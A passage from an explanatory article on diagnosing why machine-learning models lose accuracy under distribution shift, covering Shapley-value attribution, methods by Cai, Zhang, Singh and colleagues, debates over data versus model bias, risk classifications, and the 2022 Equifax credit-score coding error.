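The answers differ because the changes interact. The new scanner makes the model less accurate on healthy patients but more accurate on sick ones. The gain makes up for part of the loss when half of the patients are sick, but almost none of it when only 1% are.

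The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. It assigns about 22.0 points to the scanner and 11.7 to prevalence. In effect, it splits the 23.4 points that arise only when both changes occur equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it can't be derived from the data.

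People who ask for the "root cause" often want to know which change to undo. Subtracting 1 from every score would recover all 33.7 lost points, and returning to a population in which half of the patients are sick would recover 23.4. These add up to about 57 points, more than the total loss, so they can't be shares of it. A hospital can correct its scores but can't choose how many people are sick, so in practice the scanner is the useful answer.

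Single errors can be easier to trace than an average. Among 100,000 people screened, of whom 1,000 are sick, the new scanner causes 33,793 additional false alarms and prevents 136 missed cases. If a healthy patient's score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the scanner alone causes the false alarm. The lower prevalence doesn't change anybody's score, but it determines how many healthy patients the scanner can misclassify. To trace an error this way, the developers must know what the old scanner would have shown.

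The division also depends on how the developers measure performance. The next table gives the Shapley values, in percentage points, for three measures of the same model and the same two changes.

| Measure | Before | After | Loss from the scanner | Loss from prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 50.5% | 22.0 | 11.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.1% | 73.9% | 10.3 | 0 |
| Precision | 84.1% | 1.9% | 10.6 | 71.6 |

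### Comparing cases that old and new data share

Developers rarely know which changes have occurred. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to split a drop in performance between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y given x). The method needs some labelled new cases, but fewer than training a new model would.

The relationship between inputs and answers can only be compared where the old and new data both have cases. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives each input x a probability proportional to

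P_train(x) × P_deploy(x) / (P_train(x) + P_deploy(x))

An input that is rare in either dataset gets little weight. The method then goes from the old data to the new in three steps:

1. Replace the old inputs with the shared ones and keep the old answers. The loss rises if the shared inputs are harder than the average old input.
2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the new answers. Any rise comes from a change in P(y given x).
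3. Replace the shared inputs with the new ones. The loss rises if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Developers estimate these quantities, like importance weights, with a second classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. When there are equal numbers of each, they weight every old case by its estimated probability of being new, and every new case by its estimated probability of being old.

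Suppose 80% of patients in the old data are under 50 and 80% of those in the new data are over 50. In the old data, the error rate is 10% for younger patients and 20% for older ones. In the new data, it is 15% and 30%. The overall error rate rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution gives both age groups equal weight, so the three steps take the error rate from 12% to 15%, then to 22.5%, then to 27%. The method attributes 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 points to the patients' ages and 7.5 to the changed relationship. Changing the ages first would have attributed 6 points to the ages and 9 to the relationship, and changing the relationship first would have attributed 9 to the ages and 6 to the relationship.

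Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(y given x). This was correct, because the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. After they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

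Two other tests used training data with a biased mix of ages. When the data contained nobody over 25, most of the loss came from the third step, which suggests that new data is needed. Adding people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were included but over-represented, the first step accounted for more of the loss, which suggests reweighting the existing data. Reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These tests show that the method can recognise a cause that researchers introduced deliberately. They are weaker evidence that it can diagnose real failures, where several unknown causes may act together.

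The attribution also depends on how the developers trained the model. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use, using the same satellite images. The ordinary network lost accuracy on later images mostly because its features changed. The second network had learned features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. It lost less accuracy from changes in its features but much more from a changed relationship between features and answers, which was the main cause of its loss, so it was no more accurate overall.

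### Attribution along a causal graph

Splitting a loss into two parts is often too coarse for a model with dozens of inputs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides it further using a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The method treats each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, as a mechanism that may have changed. It uses importance weights to estimate the model's performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms, then calculates a Shapley value for each mechanism.

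In the screening test, illness affects the score, so the two mechanisms are P(y) and P(x given y). Prevalence changes the first and the scanner changes the second, which gives the split of 11.7 and 22.0 points above. If the developers drew the arrow from the score to the illness instead, the mechanisms would be P(x) and P(y given x), and the same method would attribute about 4 points to the first and 30 to the second. Both splits add up to the same loss, but only the first separates the scanner's effect from that of prevalence.

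Zhang, Singh and colleagues give a similar example with a model that predicts y as φ times x. In one case, y causes x and the mean of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, x causes y and the mean of x makes the same move. The average squared error rises by the same amount in both cases:

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The size of the rise therefore can't show which variable is responsible. They add that observational data alone generally can't reveal the direction of the causal arrows, so somebody has to supply it from other knowledge.

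The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. Such models usually lose little accuracy between these regions, so they first removed some of the older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Training on additional older patients from the Midwest reduced the rise by 36.6%, more than retraining on the combined data from both regions did. The attribution was therefore useful for choosing a repair, although the 29.5% did not exactly match the improvement.

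For tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in P(y given x), the probability of a label given the image. This result assumes that the image causes the label, which is reasonable if the label means a pathologist's judgement of the image. If the label means the tumour itself, the assumed direction should be reversed, because the tumour determines what the image shows.

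The method needs a correct graph with no unrecorded variables, which few developers have. It also requires that anything possible under a new mechanism was already possible under the old one, so it can't attribute errors on inputs outside the training support. Cai and colleagues include such errors in their third step.

### Looking for the patients who lost most

Accuracy can also fall for different reasons in different groups, and an average loss combines them. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen limit. If so, they test whether a change in a few variables would explain the loss. By convention, they calculate the effect of changed inputs before the effect of changed answers.

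The researchers used the method on a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. When the model moved from a university hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The method identified one variable, the number of emergency visits, as an explanation for both changed inputs and changed answers. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, the loss from changed inputs was no longer statistically significant.

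Their other case was a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the ROC-AUC from 69.2% to 73.0%. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables the method had identified, gave 74.8%. In a subgroup that general retraining had harmed, the ROC-AUC was 41.8% after general retraining and 66.4% after the targeted update. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the advantage of the targeted update is plausible but uncertain.

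A variable that Singh and colleagues' second test flags is only a candidate explanation, because the test assumes that the variable explains the loss and rejects it only if the data contradict this. With few cases, a wrong explanation can easily pass. The first test can also miss real losses. In one simulation, where the answers had changed only in a subgroup, it detected the change in 56% of the runs.

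*TRACE* (2026) examines the related problem of how a model's error on its original data changes when developers retrain it on shifted data. It calculates an upper limit on the size of this change from four terms: two for the gap between training and test performance, one for how much the new model's outputs differ from the old one's, and one for how far the inputs have moved. In the paper's experiments, the limit rose and fell with the real damage, so it can help developers decide whether to release the new model. But the terms are parts of the limit, not shares of the actual loss. The method also assumes covariate shift, so it can't show that P(y given x) has changed.

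### Is the data or the model to blame?

These methods take the trained model as given and look for causes in the data. Some researchers object to this starting point. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2021 that choices about the model also create or enlarge disparities between groups. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, an article on AI ethics, she points out that developers can correct the data only if they know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may infer a characteristic from other inputs. She therefore wants developers to examine the model's design and the system around it as well as the data.

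*Nonverbal Social Sensing*, an article about software that analyses people's behaviour in videos, briefly states the opposite view: "if the ground truth is biased, the algorithm will be biased". The ground truth is the set of labels the model learns from. According to the article, the risk is higher for subjective labels, such as whether a person seems worth hiring, than for simple ones, such as whether they nodded.

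The experiments with Waterbirds support Hooker's argument. Using the same training images, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies from 21.3% to 90.5%, depending on how they trained the network, so the data can't explain the differences.

But the data mattered just as much. Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.9% with ordinary training on balanced backgrounds. The failure requires both a misleading background and a training method that relies on it, and removing either one prevents most of the errors. As with the scanner and the prevalence, there is no single correct way to divide the blame. Hooker's objection about labels also applies to model-side remedies that need group labels, such as group DRO.

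The claim about biased labels describes the default outcome well. In the earlier example where doctors diagnose only 70% of sick patients, more data of the same kind would not correct the screening test's cut-off of 1.46. However, developers who know the 70% figure can move the cut-off back to 1 by flagging everyone with a predicted probability of a recorded diagnosis above 35% instead of 50%. Developers can therefore avoid biased decisions even when the labels are biased, but only by using information from outside the dataset.

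Some choices involve both the data and the model. The developers of the program for selecting patients used cost as a measure of need, which could be called either a wrong label or a wrong design. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites work that finds sources of bias at every stage from development to use. That view fits this evidence better than blaming the data or the model alone.

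### How other classifications draw the lines

Because the causes overlap, researchers can reasonably sort them in different ways. Zhang, Chan and colleagues divide risks between data and model. Tan and colleagues instead distinguish first-order risks, which come from choices in designing and building a system, from second-order risks, which are the effects of the resulting failures on the world. The biased sample from the hospital ward would be a first-order risk, and harm to patients whose illness the test misses would be a second-order risk.

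Tan and colleagues list training data and robustness as separate first-order risks. Data bias fits under training data. Dataset shift and many out-of-domain inputs fit under robustness, which concerns performance when the distribution varies. The boundary is still unclear in practice. Tan and colleagues say developers should test a chatbot on misspellings, unusual grammar and different dialects. A dialect missing from the training data could be a gap in the sample, a shift or an out-of-domain input, depending on who was supposed to use the chatbot.

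*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from a German institute for workplace safety, takes a safety engineering approach. It treats errors in the training data and failure to cover the full variety of test cases as one problem of data quality. It discusses sparse regions of the data separately, as a source of uncertainty, because an answer there can be unreliable even when the input is far from the boundary between two classes, as with the screening test's reading of 50.

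The article also groups protective measures by how they work. Developers can make the design inherently safe, add safety margins, make the system fail safely, or add separate protective devices. For instance, a robot arm could move to a safe position when its model is uncertain. This grouping is useful when the cause is unknown, because the robot can stop whether the uncertainty comes from a biased sample or a new object.

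Tan and colleagues list implementation, which includes ordinary programming mistakes, as a separate risk. None of the data-level and model-level risks in the classification by Zhang, Chan and colleagues is a software fault, so a developer who used only that classification to diagnose a sudden drop in performance could look for drift when the cause was a bug.

### A software fault that looked like drift

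Equifax, an American company that supplies credit scores to lenders, sent out wrong scores for about three weeks in the spring of 2022. Executives of two AI companies, who had no evidence from inside Equifax, gave VentureBeat (2022) different explanations. One said the problem appeared to be errors in the data that fed a machine-learning model. The other suggested data drift, a broad term for unexpected changes in a model's data.

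Equifax (2022) described a "coding issue" on an old server between 17 March and 6 April. According to a later order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator (CFPB, 2025), Equifax changed its code on 17 March, after which some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas then received wrong inputs. The regulator found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live server.

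The date-dependent inputs probably included the age of a customer's oldest account and the number of recent credit applications, which National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) lists, citing an anonymous source. If the fixed date were a year too early, for example, a five-year-old account would appear to be four years old. A statistical test could detect that accounts suddenly looked younger, but it couldn't distinguish the fault from an influx of customers with newer accounts. Retraining the model on such inputs would fit it to the fault, and its scores would become wrong again once somebody corrected the code.

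Recalculating the inputs from the original records is a more direct test. Equifax said that the information in its credit reports was unaffected and that it sent lenders updated scores. If the same records produce different scores before and after a software change, customers' behaviour can't explain the difference.

Equifax and the CFPB give different accounts of the damage. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had their scores shift by 25 points or more. The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 had a decrease of 25 points or more. These figures can all be right, because Equifax's figure appears to include scores that were too high. The CFPB also says that the error lasted until 8 April, two days longer than Equifax said.

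The executive who suggested drift had included software bugs among its possible causes and advised companies to check for faulty data first, so the Equifax error was drift by his definition. Under the narrower definition of dataset shift as a change in the cases a model is used on, the error was a shift in the model's inputs but not in the customers they described.
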